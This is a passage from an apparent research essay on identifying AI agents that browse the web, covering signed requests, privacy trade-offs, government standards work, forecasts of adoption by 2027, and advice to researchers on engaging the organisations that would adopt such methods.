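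No authority requires signatures. Websites can refuse agents that lack them, but few seem ready to do so. DataDome, which sells bot protection, tested 21,491 popular sites and found that 65% let in all ten of its test bots, as reported in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026). Services such as Cloudflare could change this faster than individual site owners because they check signatures for many sites at once.

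It is unclear what an AI agent's identifier should identify. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, points out that knowing which software made a request reveals little about whether the software has permission to make it. If an agent passes part of a task to another agent, the website may need to know who authorised the second one. The agent's behaviour cannot supply this information, because the same instruction can lead an agent to act differently each time, as *AI Identity* (2026) explains.

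More identification can also harm users. In Flanagan's example, someone asks an agent to find a cheap flight that suits their medical condition and gets them to a job interview they are hiding from their employer. If websites could link such requests to one person, they would learn far more about that person than they do from ordinary browsing. Cloudflare already lets sites use a coded user ID to act against a single account behind a shared agent. This spares the agent's other users, but a code that stayed the same across sites would let those sites combine their records on each user.

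US government bodies are still working out how to identify AI agents. NIST, the US standards agency, published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026) in October. Two months earlier, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said the government had no unified way to identify AI agents across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

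Signed requests therefore get half a point each for payer, rivals, parties, measure and power, and nothing for the other three. That makes 2½, the same as HTTPS in 2014. A system that proved to any website what the user had authorised would score about 5. It would need users, agent companies and websites to cooperate. Nobody has agreed what it should reveal, and a website could not check whether the agent had understood its instructions.

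Based on these scores, if researchers repeat the index at the end of 2027 with 30 agents chosen by the same criteria, there is about a 70% chance that at least eight will document that they sign their web requests by default. Thirteen of the original 30 were business workflow tools, many of which rarely visit outside websites, so eight would be nearly half of the other 17. There is about an 80% chance that no more than three will document a way for any website to verify what the user authorised. This excludes card payments, where Visa and Mastercard have already built systems on signed requests.

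If fewer than eight sign, the questions will have led to an underestimate of how much agent companies gain from going unrecognised. If four or more can prove what the user authorised, the questions will have made cooperation look less likely than it was. A law requiring either measure before then would invalidate that half of the test.

### What can a researcher do early?

The easiest step is to interview the people who would have to adopt the method, before building much of it. For Content Credentials, that would have included the staff who handle uploads at social media companies, as well as the camera makers and AI companies that attach the records. It is useful to ask what the measure would cost them, what they would lose if competitors did not use it, and who in the company could approve it. People tend to be polite about a stranger's research, so an offer to run a trial on a real product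 is better evidence of interest than praise. Interviews can also uncover obstacles that work on the algorithm would not reveal. For example, product teams told Holstein and colleagues that they could not collect the data that fairness methods needed.

Researchers can design a method so that outsiders can check whether a company is using it. For signed agents, a public web page could show visitors whether their agent's signature is valid. A journalist could then test ten agents in an afternoon without asking any company for access. Some methods are harder to check this way. For example, a public detector for a text watermark also helps people who want to remove the mark. The designer could instead plan for an independent laboratory to hold the detector, and find out early whether companies would agree to that.

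A paper that ends by calling on "policymakers" or "industry" to act should name the organisation it means, the decision that organisation would have to make, and the powers and staff it has for the job. For agent identifiers, the IETF can write the standard but cannot make anyone follow it. Meta and OpenAI decide whether their agents sign, and websites and companies such as Cloudflare decide whether to turn away agents that don't. Cloudflare has announced a coalition to take the wider problem to standards bodies, but as of early November 2026 it had not named the members. A researcher who wants signatures to spread could start by asking Cloudflare who the members are and whether any would refuse unsigned agents.
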